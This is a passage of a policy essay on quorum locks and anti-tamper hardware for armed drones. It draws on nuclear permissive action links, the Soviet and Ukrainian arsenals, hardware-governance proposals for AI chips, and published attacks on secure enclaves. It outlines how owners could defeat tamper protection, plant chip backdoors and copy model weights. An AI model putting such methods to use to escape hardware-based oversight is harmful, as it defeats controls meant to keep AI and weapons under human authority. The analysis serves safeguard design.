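A check can also mislead the people who rely on it. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft while humans were "in the loop". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says automation was part of the reason the operators did not understand what the system was doing. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time an AI system asks a person to approve a particular strike, it is far too late for that person to exercise real control. Keyholders who approve whole operations would decide earlier, but they too might depend on maps and target lists prepared by the ruler's staff.

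False reassurance does more harm if it persuades a legislature to replace soldiers sooner. The Senate committee combined its rules on human judgment with advice to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. This shows how easily safeguards and faster adoption can go together, though it doesn't prove that the rules made the senators more enthusiastic.

Suppose that a legislature has a 30 percent chance of automating its army without a check and a 90 percent chance with one, and that a ruler can seize power only with an automated army. Suppose also that removing the check takes twelve months, that every warning that comes with at least three months left stops the ruler, and that the check deters nobody. The check then prevents 61 percent of attempts. If the danger from an automated army without a check is set at 1, the expected danger is 0.30 without the check and 0.9 × 0.39 ≈ 0.35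 with it, so the check makes the country less safe.

If the check raised the chance of automation only to 60 percent, the danger would fall to about 0.23. But if engineers could also remove the check in six months, the danger would rise to about 0.44. Faster removal would thus make a useful check harmful, unless the legislature noticed and slowed the replacement of soldiers.

The objection fails if the state would automate its army anyway, for example because a rival already has. The check then adds no danger, and even a small chance of stopping a ruler is worth having if the check costs little. If the legislature can still choose whether to automate, it should decide how many soldiers to keep as if the drones had no check.

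## What nuclear weapon locks show about a state that holds the weapon

No state is known to have put a quorum lock on armed drones, so nobody knows from experience how long a ruler would need to remove one. States have much more experience with locks on nuclear weapons, which the United States has used since the 1960s. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with a large nuclear arsenal, but Moscow controlled the launch codes.

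### Locks against allies

In the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons across Western Europe because it feared a Soviet invasion and could not keep enough soldiers there to stop one. Some of these weapons were in the hands of allied forces. Around 1960, inspectors sent by Congress found a German aircraft ready for takeoff with American nuclear weapons on board and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

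In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the installation of permissive action links (PALs), coded locks built into nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, identifies distrust of allies as the original motive. Officials also worried that Soviet troops might overrun a base and capture the weapons. In an email the same year, *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin wrote that the locks had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". That is probably too strong, since in a declassified passage he quotes elsewhere, the locks were expected to protect against "individual psychotics" and to deter unauthorized use by troops holding the weapons. None of these purposes involved restraining the president.

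American officers at first opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock might fail in war. Many senior generals also distrusted Kennedy, whom they considered too young and too liberal (Bellovin, 2025, *When your security is too secure*). The officers later accepted the locks because locked weapons could be kept near the front line without the risk that the Soviets would capture and use them.

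Encrypting the targeting model could give commanders the same protection for captured drones, but a single key held by the commander would provide it just as well as a key split among five people. The military's eventual acceptance of PALs is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a quorum.

The locks spread slowly even after Kennedy's order. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974, and in 1981 half of all PALs were mechanical combination locks. Missiles based in the United States had a related lock on the launcher, but its code was 00000000. Bellovin attributes this partly to the Pentagon's fear that a malfunction would prevent a launch. The military set real codes after Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, took the matter to Congress.

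The missile crews also had a two-person rule, which required two officers to turn two keys, several meters apart, within a few seconds of each other. According to Bellovin, launch officers worked out that one person could turn both keys by fastening a spoon to one and pulling it with a string. The locks and keys all worked as designed, but they no longer ensured that two people took part. To know whether a drone's authorization check is real, keyholders would need to test it themselves, including which codes it accepts, and not just confirm that the lock is installed.

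### From combination locks to self-disabling weapons

The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half the combination. This simple form of shared control was much weaker than Shamir's secret sharing, because each half reveals part of the secret. Someone who knows two of the four digits has only 100 combinations to try instead of 10,000, and at ten seconds each could try all 100 in less than 17 minutes.

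Designers then moved to coded switches, first electromechanical and later electronic, and buried them deep inside the weapon. The switch interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm itself. In general, Bellovin advises finding the one path that every use of the weapon must take and blocking that path.

He distinguishes a PAL, which sits inside the weapon's own protective barrier, from a "use control system" on the missile or aircraft that carries it. Someone who removes a warhead from its missile leaves the use control system behind, but the PAL stays with the warhead. A check in the drones' orchestration software has the same weakness as a use control system.

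Recent PAL codes have only six or 12 digits, which is long enough for a weapon that permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. If it allowed ten guesses, an attacker would have one chance in 100,000 of finding a six-digit code and one in 100 billion of finding a 12-digit code. The same codes would be far too short for an encrypted file, which an attacker could copy and test on a computer. The weapons also respond to several kinds of code, and different groups of weapons have different arming codes, so a president can release some weapons and leave the rest locked.

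An attacker might also try to bypass the lock without guessing the code. According to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), in 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on making an indestructible lock and began designing weapons that would become unusable if anyone interfered with the lock. Some later weapons had a protective skin that, if penetrated, caused damage that made a detonation impossible.

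Stein and Feaver reported that experts were remarkably confident that someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. If the experts were right, a lock can stop even a very capable state from detonating a weapon it holds.

Outsiders can't check this, because the designs are secret. After years of research, Bellovin said he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work, and said only that bypassing the newest type did not appear possible. More is publicly known about the tamper protection on commercial chips, since anyone can buy a chip and attack it.

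### Why the builder matters

One party designed permissive action links (PALs) to lock out another. A German pilot with an American bomb had not designed the lock, did not know the code, and could not order an American factory to make a bomb without it. A ruler who controls both the drones and the industry that makes them can order drones built without the lock.

Control of the weapons plant matters even if the lock is perfect. According to Stein and Feaver, a weapon that had disabled itself had to go back to the plant for reassembly. A disabled warhead was therefore close to useless to a thief or an ally, but the United States owned the plant and could repair the warhead there, presumably leaving out the lock.

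| Weapon | Who built the lock | Who holds the weapon | Who controls the codes | Who could rebuild it without the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb on a German aircraft | United States | German air force | United States | United States |
| American bomb on an American aircraft | United States | American air force | United States | United States |
| Soviet missile in Ukraine, 1992 | Russian and Ukrainian factories | Troops on Ukrainian soil | Moscow | Russia, and perhaps Ukraine in time |
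| Drone with a three-of-five quorum | The state | The state's armed forces | Five keyholders | The state |

In the first row, the holder depends on another state for everything except possession. In the last row, the ruler lacks only the keys.

Self-disabling also works better for a warhead than for software. A warhead contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is scarce and slow to produce, so an attacker who triggers the mechanism loses a weapon that is hard to replace. A drone that erases its targeting model when someone opens it loses only a file, and the ruler may have another copy.

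PALs are a better precedent for a state that imports its drones. Suppose a small country with no drone industry buys 10,000 locked drones from abroad, and the manufacturer keeps the designs and the signing keys. The country's ruler would be in roughly the position of the German air force. But the manufacturer's government could disable the country's army, and few states would accept that in order to restrain their own ruler.

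### Who can give the order

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents people from using a weapon without an order from above, but it does not require those at the top to get anyone else's agreement. As Bellovin summarized American law in 2004, only the president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents had also delegated this authority so that the country could still retaliate if an attack killed its leadership. Unlike a quorum, which requires several people to agree, delegation lets more people give the order alone. Since the Cold War, American practice has given neither Congress nor the secretary of defense a veto over a president's order.

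The president carries a card with codes that prove his identity to the military. These are separate from the PAL codes, which the military distributes in encrypted form. The card's codes protect what Torges calls integrity of command by making it hard for an impostor to issue an order. They don't stop a real president from ordering an unjustified attack. The only remaining obstacle is that the people who receive the order might refuse to carry it out.

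The Soviet Union had something closer to a quorum at the top. Blair writes in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R* (1992) that no one person could send all the codes needed to use nuclear weapons. The president, the defense minister, the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the nuclear forces all had to consent and take part, except in some extreme wartime conditions. The designers made the safeguards stricter at higher levels of command because an improper order from the top could do the most damage. A nuclear state that feared a surprise attack was willing to require several approvals, which weakens the argument that no serious military would accept them.

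But all the Soviet approvers belonged to the same small leadership, and Blair did not think any safeguard could reliably withstand widespread collusion among them. In August 1991, a group of senior officials tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, they cut communications to his holiday home in Crimea, including those of the officers guarding his nuclear briefcase, which was part of the system for authorizing a strike. *The Power of the NPT* (Budjeryn 2016) notes that the defense minister and the chief of the general staff also had briefcases. The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters, so they had isolated one approver and already had another on their side.

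Blair judged that the system was compromised but still prevented any unauthorized use during the coup attempt. People outside the plot may have helped. Budjeryn cites a report that the commander of the strategic rocket forces lowered the missiles' state of alert, apparently to keep the plotters from launching them. The coup attempt was a weak test of the system, though, because nuclear missiles are of little use for seizing a capital, and there is no evidence that the plotters tried to fire any. Armed drones would be far more useful to plotters, so the drones' keyholders would face more pressure.

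### Ukraine's arsenal and the rule of four approvals

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers on its soil. The missiles were 130 SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. The bombers had at least 500 nuclear cruise missiles. This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but Moscow still controlled its launch.

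For a short time, the arsenal was also subject to an approval rule. On December 21, 1991, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan decided that any use of the former Soviet weapons should require the agreement of all four leaders, according to Skootsky's *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995). Nine days later, another agreement left the decision to Russia, in consultation with the other three. Sinovets and Budjeryn add in *Interpreting the Bomb* (2017) that the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, allegedly signed a secret decree allowing him to skip the consultation in an emergency.

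Within days, a requirement for four approvals had become a requirement for one leader to talk to the others. Nobody had built the rule into the missiles, so Russia could avoid it without breaking any lock.

Ukraine then tried to get a real veto. Its leaders worried that Moscow might launch missiles from Ukrainian soil and that Ukraine would suffer the retaliation. In April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk and his defense council met the country's leading weapons experts. The head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, told them that Ukraine could not add a "blocking button" to the command system without Russia's agreement.

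Kravchuk got a telephone line instead. Launch orders from Moscow normally passed through a rocket army headquarters in the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia, and the commander there was supposed to call Kravchuk for approval before passing them on. But the Los Angeles Times article *Ukraine Wants Own Finger on Nuclear Button* (1993) reported that nothing physically prevented the commander from launching without that approval. Blair thought Kravchuk could order communications cut at Vinnytsia, but that Moscow could bypass the headquarters in an emergency.

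Ukrainian legislators discussed stronger measures, including dumping sand on the missile silos. This crude method would have required neither a code nor Russia's consent. The people guarding a weapon can usually disable it much more easily than they can use it. The same would be true of officers at a drone base who opposed a ruler, as long as the ruler still needed people to guard the drones.

Ukraine's failure to get a button that could block a launch suggests that keyholders should insist on a veto before the weapons exist. Once one party controls the command system, the others can't add a veto without its help.

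### How long the Soviet locks might have held

Senior Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine was trying to break the codes, especially those on its air-launched cruise missiles and bombs, and would need an estimated six months to a year. They had an obvious interest in alarming the West, which could press Ukraine to disarm. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite other estimates from 1993, ranging from six to 18 months, of how long Ukraine would need to gain launch control. In the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (2020), Mariana Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn similarly conclude that Ukraine lacked important parts of a nuclear weapons program but could have developed them "in a relatively short time".

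If a drone lock lasted equally long, its value would depend heavily on where in this range its lifetime fell. At the 10 percent monthly chance of detection assumed earlier, the chance of a warning at least three months before the project finished would be 27 percent for a six-month project and 79 percent for an 18-month one.

None of these estimates is based on a known case of someone breaking a lock. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that the Russian military and the CIA allegedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in early and mid-1993. They caution that these reports are hard to corroborate or to distinguish from Russian efforts to raise the alarm. Kravchuk later maintained that Ukraine had never seriously considered taking independent control, and the former chief of its general staff said nobody had asked his staff to prepare options for doing so. Both men had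 reasons to play the matter down, so it remains unclear whether anyone in Ukraine made a serious attempt.

It is also unclear how good the locks were. Bellovin recounts that the Soviets declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". The watchers came from the military, the KGB and the Communist Party's political officers. Budjeryn, by contrast, describes electronic locks on the warheads, with further systems to block and report attempts to bypass them. In 1992, Blair described strict electronic controls on the land-based missiles but said that many cruise missiles had a lock only on the container or launcher. He later dismissed the locks on Ukraine's cruise missiles as "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

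Sources disagree even about where the codes were held. Blair says that the general staff in Moscow held the codes for unlocking strategic weapons. But according to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, preplanned launch codes stayed in the rocket army's underground command centers, though authority to launch remained in Moscow. If some of the necessary codes were in bunkers on Ukrainian soil, the officers' loyalty to Moscow was part of what kept Ukraine from using the weapons. Many of the troops swore allegiance to Ukraine during 1993.

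The Russian officers' figure is therefore weak evidence about American PALs, which may have been much stronger. It also does not contradict Stein and Feaver, who were judging a different design.

Ukraine was also better able to defeat the locks than the German air force, because its factories had helped build the Soviet arsenal. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that the blocking devices on the SS-19 missile were largely made in Ukraine, while those on the SS-24 came from Russia. A ruler with a weapons industry would be more like Ukraine than like the German air force, and would probably have even better access to the designs.

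### What breaking the codes would not have given Ukraine

Even if Ukraine had broken every code, it would still have lacked a useful deterrent against Russia. The SS-24s were built in Ukraine, which could maintain them, but they could not hit targets closer than about 2,000 kilometers, according to SIPRI. Sinovets and Budjeryn put the minimum at 2,700 kilometers. Moscow is too close by either figure. The SS-19s could reach closer targets, but they were built in Russia and used a toxic, corrosive fuel, and SIPRI judged that Ukraine could not maintain them properly. Aiming either type at new targets would probably have required satellite data that Ukraine did not have.

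The codes were thus only one of several things Ukraine needed from Russia. This supports the case for dividing control of a weapon's parts, since a holder who defeats the lock may still need spare parts, maintenance and data from someone else. It also makes Ukraine a poor example for judging how well a lock works alone.

SIPRI made a nuclear version of the omission argument when it considered whether Ukraine might remove the warheads from its missiles and use them as simple bombs. It called this a convoluted route for a country that already had most of what it needed to build such bombs from scratch.

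Making new weapons would have been slow for Ukraine, though. In mid-1993, its space agency estimated that a new guidance system for the SS-24s, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost about $3 billion. *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) reports that Ukrainian scientists expected enrichment alone to take five to seven years. Breaking the locks would have taken six to 18 months, which is several times faster.

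Unlike with nuclear weapons, building unlocked drones would probably be faster than breaking the locks on existing ones. A lock that resisted attack for 18 months would add little delay if a factory that already had the design, the chips and a targeting model could build several hundred unlocked drones in a few weeks. Nuclear locks are more effective because nuclear material is scarce, and drone locks would have the same advantage only if drones required an equally scarce part.

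### Why Ukraine never put the locks to the test

Almost 25 months passed between the end of the Soviet Union and the agreement that settled the dispute. This is longer than the highest estimate of the time Ukraine would have needed to gain launch control, so the locks alone probably don't explain why it never did. Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that hardly anyone in Ukraine's leadership wanted a nuclear deterrent. Most saw the arsenal as bargaining power and as proof that Ukraine was Russia's equal as a successor to the Soviet Union.

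On January 14, 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on terms for Ukraine to give up the weapons. Ukraine received security assurances and compensation for the uranium in the strategic warheads. SIPRI valued the compensation at about $1 billion, and most of it came as fuel for nuclear power plants. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons on December 5, 1994, and by 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia.

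The delay the locks imposed may have helped by giving diplomats time to work. But the diplomats could also offer and threaten a great deal. Ukraine badly needed foreign aid and depended on Russia for nuclear fuel, and taking control of the weapons would have brought isolation and perhaps a Russian attack. A legislature or a court facing its own ruler might have nothing comparable to offer.

Ukraine's leaders also gave up weapons they could not fire and had mostly never wanted to fire. A ruler who planned to use drones against domestic opponents would have a much stronger reason to finish breaking the lock.

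## Whether tamper protection can withstand a state that owns the device

A ruler's most direct way around the approval requirement is to have engineers open the drones. Each drone contains the public keys it uses to check orders, but not the keyholders' secret keys. It also contains its own private key, which it uses to decrypt the message that unlocks its targeting model. While the drone is in use, its memory also holds the model in readable form. Anti-tamper protection has to keep the drone's private key and the model secret, and prevent anyone from altering the approval check or the stored public keys.

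### How the protections work

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if an attack costs more than some of those attackers can pay. Tamper-evident protection lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys. By these definitions, the same drone could be tamper-proof against a militia but only tamper-resistant against a state.

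Seals and cameras are the simplest tamper-evident measures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest borrowing both from the monitoring of nuclear materials. They note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data center's chips without being noticed. A seal helps only if an inspector checks it and someone acts on the finding, so it is useless against a ruler who opens the drones publicly.

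Sensors can trigger the erasure of a device's keys without an inspector. A thin conductor winds through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit constantly measures its resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts or bends the conductor, the measurement changes and the circuit deletes the keys. Designers can add sensors for light, radiation, temperature and unusual voltages. They can also make the device destroy its chip, for instance by blowing fuses or igniting a thin layer of reactive metal on the chip's surface.

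Tamper sensors need electricity, so an attacker could wait for the battery to run down. A designer can make the drone erase its keys before that happens, but then forgetting to recharge the battery disables the drone. Vibration, cold and crashes can also cause false alarms. If each drone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm every month, a force of 10,000 would lose about ten drones a month.

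Hard coatings and metal shields make the chip slower and more expensive to reach. A working chip also gives off radio signals that can reveal its secrets, and a shield weakens them. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the security circuits next to fragile parts, so that an attacker who cuts towards the circuits is likely to break something the chip needs to work.

A device can also derive its key from tiny manufacturing differences that make every chip or enclosure electrically unique. It measures these differences and recalculates the key each time it starts, so no key exists while the power is off. If the measurements come from the enclosure, drilling through the wall changes them and permanently destroys the key, without the need for a battery. But Petrie and Aarne say the calculation may take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks. The calculated key also passes through wires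 and registers where good laboratory equipment might read it.

The last method is to fix a key or a piece of code permanently in the chip at manufacture. This gives the chip a root of trust that no software update can replace, but nobody can replace the key if it leaks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on AMD's Milan server processors that extracted a root secret of this kind using software alone.

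| Protection | What it protects | How a state that owns the drones could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Evidence that someone opened the drone | Keep inspectors away, or open the drones publicly |
| Sensors that erase keys | Keys and model in a finished drone | Practice on spare drones until a method works |
| Coatings and shields | The chip's circuits and signals | Use better equipment for longer |
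| Key from physical differences | The key while the power is off | Attack while the device is running |
| Key or code fixed at manufacture | The first steps in starting the chip | Keep a copy of the key, or make different chips |

### What armed forces use them for

The American military has required tamper protection for decades, mainly to keep foreigners from learning how its weapons work. GAO (2008), the audit office of Congress, said weapons are at risk when they are exported, stolen, lost, or damaged in combat. In 1999 the Pentagon adopted a policy that asked each service to add protective devices in software and hardware. Putting the policy into practice took longer, and GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) found that the Pentagon needed to better support program managers in implementing the protection.

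Anti-tamper measures are meant only to "deter and/or delay" the exploitation of a weapon's technology, including alteration of the weapon, according to the definition in AcqNotes' *Anti-Tamper*, an unofficial guide to Pentagon purchasing. Delay is often enough when an enemy captures a missile, because if the enemy needs ten years to understand it, the technology will be at least ten years old by then. Protection meant to restrain a ruler has to last longer, because old drones would still be dangerous to a crowd.

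Arms exports are the closest military precedent for a lock that has to resist the weapon's lawful owner. DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, a 2005 change to the American manual for foreign arms sales, reserves the government's right to build tamper protection into weapons it offers to other states. The buyer owns the weapon and can take it apart at leisure but, like the German air force with its American bombs, has no control over the factory. The purpose also differs, since the Department of Defense directive that governs this work, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), is about protecting "critical program information", which a head of state can simply ask for.

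### A design meant to resist states

Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed second processor with a more ambitious aim, which is to support agreements between rival states. It might enforce a promise not to train models above a certain size, for example. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it could monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip, sign statements about what the chip had done, and optionally block uses that break the agreed rules. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device could disable the chip permanently.

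All parties would be able to inspect the design. A drone version could refuse to run the targeting software without the keyholders' approval.

Petrie and colleagues write that future enclosures would have to "resist even highly-motivated nation states". In the companion engineering report, Petrie and Aarne concede that states can likely compromise the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. When they wrote, only four devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but someone had broken an older IBM model.

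The makers of these devices publish little about how the protections work. Such secrecy is common in hardware security, where Petrie and Aarne think attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography. But a device can't depend on a secret design if every party can inspect it, or if it is meant to restrain a ruler whose own engineers probably designed it.

The enclosure must be stronger if the state doesn't mind getting caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape notice, from overt ones, who break their commitments openly. Tamper-evident protection may be enough to deter a covert adversary. An overt one could have thousands of experts look for a flaw and then exploit it in one device after another, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before they reach the authorization rules. A ruler might start as a covert adversary and become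 an overt one on the day of a coup.

Engineers have built very little of this. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power consumption, and outline a $10 million to $100 million program to build a working version. They wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. But in April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that nobody had yet manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack.

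The program's first enclosure would also be only tamper-evident. Petrie and Aarne would leave to a possible separate project the enclosures that can withstand an openly hostile state, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge might be better able to judge whether these are feasible. Relying on governments' judgment is reasonable for a treaty, because each government can consult its own experts. But if the enclosure is meant to constrain a head of state, the ruler's agencies may know how to defeat it while the judge and the legislators have to guess whether it is secure.

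Some of the engineering would be easier in a drone. Petrie and Aarne have to remove as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a sealed box without leaving holes that an attacker could use, and a small drone's computer produces far less heat. But a data center can constantly protect its chips with guards and cameras, while a drone operates outdoors in the hands of the armed forces.

### Three tiers of adversary

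Ansari's study reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and asks which attackers each could withstand. It sorts the attackers into three tiers.

The first tier is companies trying to avoid license fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, and Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. The second tier is well-funded non-state groups that operate where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy equipment that infers a chip's secrets from its power consumption or disrupts the chip at a critical moment, but they would attack selected chips rather than whole fleets.

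The third tier consists of states with specialized semiconductor laboratories, which can open a chip, read signals inside it and edit its circuits. Ansari judges such attacks realistic on individual chips but not at scale, because working on thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible" even for a very capable state. The more serious danger is that a state plants a backdoor, a hidden way around the check, during design, packaging or manufacturing, so that every chip in a production run contains it. Ansari therefore concludes that hardware for enforcing AI agreements should be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof, so that a state that attacks its own chips leaves traces inspectors can find later.

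This verdict is less reassuring for drones than for data centers. Suppose a state has ten machines that can each alter one chip per working day. Converting all 10,000 drones would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years, which supports Ansari's point. But converting 500, which might be enough for a coup, would take only ten weeks. To copy the targeting model, the state would need only one successful attack on an unlocked drone.

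The tamper-evident standard also relies on somebody outside the state to respond to tampering. Under a treaty, a rival government can respond to a broken seal by rearming or leaving the agreement. When a ruler breaks the seals on the state's own drones, domestic courts, legislators and officers have to respond, and their response comes too late if the drones are already in the streets.

Ansari bases these judgments on published research, not on experiments or a survey of experts, and acknowledges that classified work may be further ahead. But the finding about existing chips is well supported. Ansari quotes the research organization RAND, which reported that the security features in today's leading AI chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The designers of these features wanted to keep customers who share a cloud computer from spying on each other, and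 did not expect the computer's owner to physically attack it.

### Breaking secure enclaves for less than $1,000

In 2025, academic researchers did roughly that with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. This lets a customer rent a computer from a cloud company without letting the company see the data. A quorum lock needs the same separation, with the ruler running the chip and the keyholders controlling the model.

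All three attacks used a small device between the processor and its memory. In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with a module that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government with access to the machine could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. In WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue broke the protection of Intel's older enclaves. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) estimates that the devices used in these two attacks cost between $50 and $1,000.

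*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third attack, which extended the method to newer servers, and reports that hobbyists could build the equipment from secondhand parts for less than $1,000. The researchers took a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and extracted the secret key that the Intel processor uses to prove its enclave is genuine. With that key they could make an unprotected computer look protected. They also ran work on Nvidia AI chips outside the protected mode while passing the check meant to confirm that mode, and extracted signing keys from a protected program on AMD's newest server processors.

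| Attack | Cost of the device | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Less than 50 euros | Memory protection on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Intel's older enclaves |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | Newer Intel and AMD enclaves, and the check on Nvidia's protected mode |

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) replied to the first two attacks that it had never claimed its memory encryption would stop someone with physical access, and that it would not list the attacks as a vulnerability. It added that an optional feature in newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel's short notice about the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), left this position unchanged. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution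 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope.

A quick repair is unlikely. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued them, partly because they were slow. Users have instead started to check that a machine is in a building they trust. A keyholder can't do this with a drone, because the armed forces own every hangar.

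These attacks all reach data on its way to memory outside the processor. Petrie and colleagues would put the memory inside the sealed enclosure, so the attacks don't show that a purpose-built lock would fail. They are a bigger problem for the idea of training the targeting model on commercial chips with encrypted memory, so that the ruler's laboratory never has a readable copy. Technicians with a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment might make the machines look protected while they copied the weights. Until better chips exist, the keyholders' inspectors would have to guard the computers in person throughout training.

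Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues, but it fell by a factor of at least 170 once somebody looked for a cheaper way. Any claim that defeating a drone's enclosure would cost, say, $100,000 per drone therefore deserves similar suspicion until independent teams have tried hard to do it for less.

### What ownership adds

A thief with one stolen drone may get only one attempt to open it before it erases its keys, but a state with 10,000 drones can fail many times and keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. The thief will probably fail, but a state that tries on 100 drones has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and with 200 drones the chance rises to 98 percent. These figures probably understate the state's advantage, because its engineers learn from each failure.

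The state also has time, since nobody will come to take the drones back. It has the design files, which show where the sensors are and what sets them off. If it has a chip industry, it also has the equipment it needs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers need ways to inspect and modify faulty chips, and that attackers can use the same methods. Because the work is legal, or at least official, the government can order the company that made the enclosure to help.

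How much an attacker gains by breaking into a drone depends on the secrets it holds. If all 10,000 drones share one secret key, extracting it from one drone compromises the rest, so each drone should have its own. A drone in storage never holds the threshold key needed to decrypt the model, so even a total failure of its enclosure doesn't reveal the model.

The next time the quorum unlocks the drone, even for an exercise, engineers who have already extracted its private key can intercept the unlocking message, decrypt it and copy the model. They might also be able to decrypt any earlier unlocking message they had recorded, unless the drone makes a temporary key for each unlocking and erases it afterwards.

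The keyholders can make this harder by choosing which drones to unlock. Suppose engineers have extracted the private keys of 20 drones, and the quorum then unlocks 200 for an exercise. If the ruler's staff choose the 200, they will include one of the 20. If the keyholders choose at random, the chance of including at least one is about 33 percent. This is an improvement for a single exercise, but over five exercises the chance rises to about 87 percent.

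A check on signed orders contains no secret worth copying, but the state's engineers have to alter it in every drone they want to use. Enclosures therefore protect the check better than they protect the model, because the engineers have to defeat them hundreds of times instead of once.

Engineers can avoid the enclosure entirely by replacing the sealed chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that each checks the identity of the others and won't work with one it doesn't recognize. The motor controller might then reject a new computer. But a motor controller is not hard to replace either, and replacing every part that rejects the new chip would nearly amount to building a new drone.

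### Protecting the design of the next batch

Tamper protection protects secrets in finished devices, but it has no effect on what the factory makes next. A ruler who controls the factory can have it openly produce chips without the authorization check, or produce chips that seem to contain the check but also have a backdoor.

A backdoor is worse in one respect than building up a force of unlocked drones, which takes time and which people may notice. If all 10,000 supposedly locked drones contain a circuit that accepts one secret message in place of three approvals, a ruler can unlock the whole force in an afternoon.

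Backdoors can be very hard to find. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state that helps design the hardware might make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Such a flaw could pass for an ordinary mistake. O'Gara and colleagues add that as chips become more complex, attackers have a harder time finding the security circuits, but so do defenders looking for hidden circuits.

Inspectors can do much more during manufacture than afterwards. Petrie and colleagues describe how this might work between states. Experts from each side would go through the design and ask for a justification of every suspicious choice. They would dismantle randomly chosen finished chips to check that the circuits match the published design. The factories would make the security parts separately from other products, under close supervision. Within a single state, the courts, the opposition and the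 keyholders could each appoint experts to do the same.

Random sampling works well against a factory that alters only some chips. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 chips have a backdoor and a scan has a 50 percent chance of spotting it. Inspectors would have to scan, and so destroy, about 90 chips for a 90 percent chance of finding one. If every chip has the backdoor, five scans give a 97 percent chance, but only if each scan is an independent test. If the inspectors' method can't detect this type of backdoor, it will miss it in every chip, no matter how many they scan.

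Using several manufacturers would give partial protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on guarantee processors from different companies and comparing the results. If a drone had three processors and could act only when at least two agreed, a ruler would have to corrupt two manufacturers. Another option is a chip whose circuits engineers configure after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer can't easily plant a backdoor in the check because it doesn't know where on the chip the check will be. But whoever controls the configuration can remove the check, so the keyholders would have to approve every configuration change.

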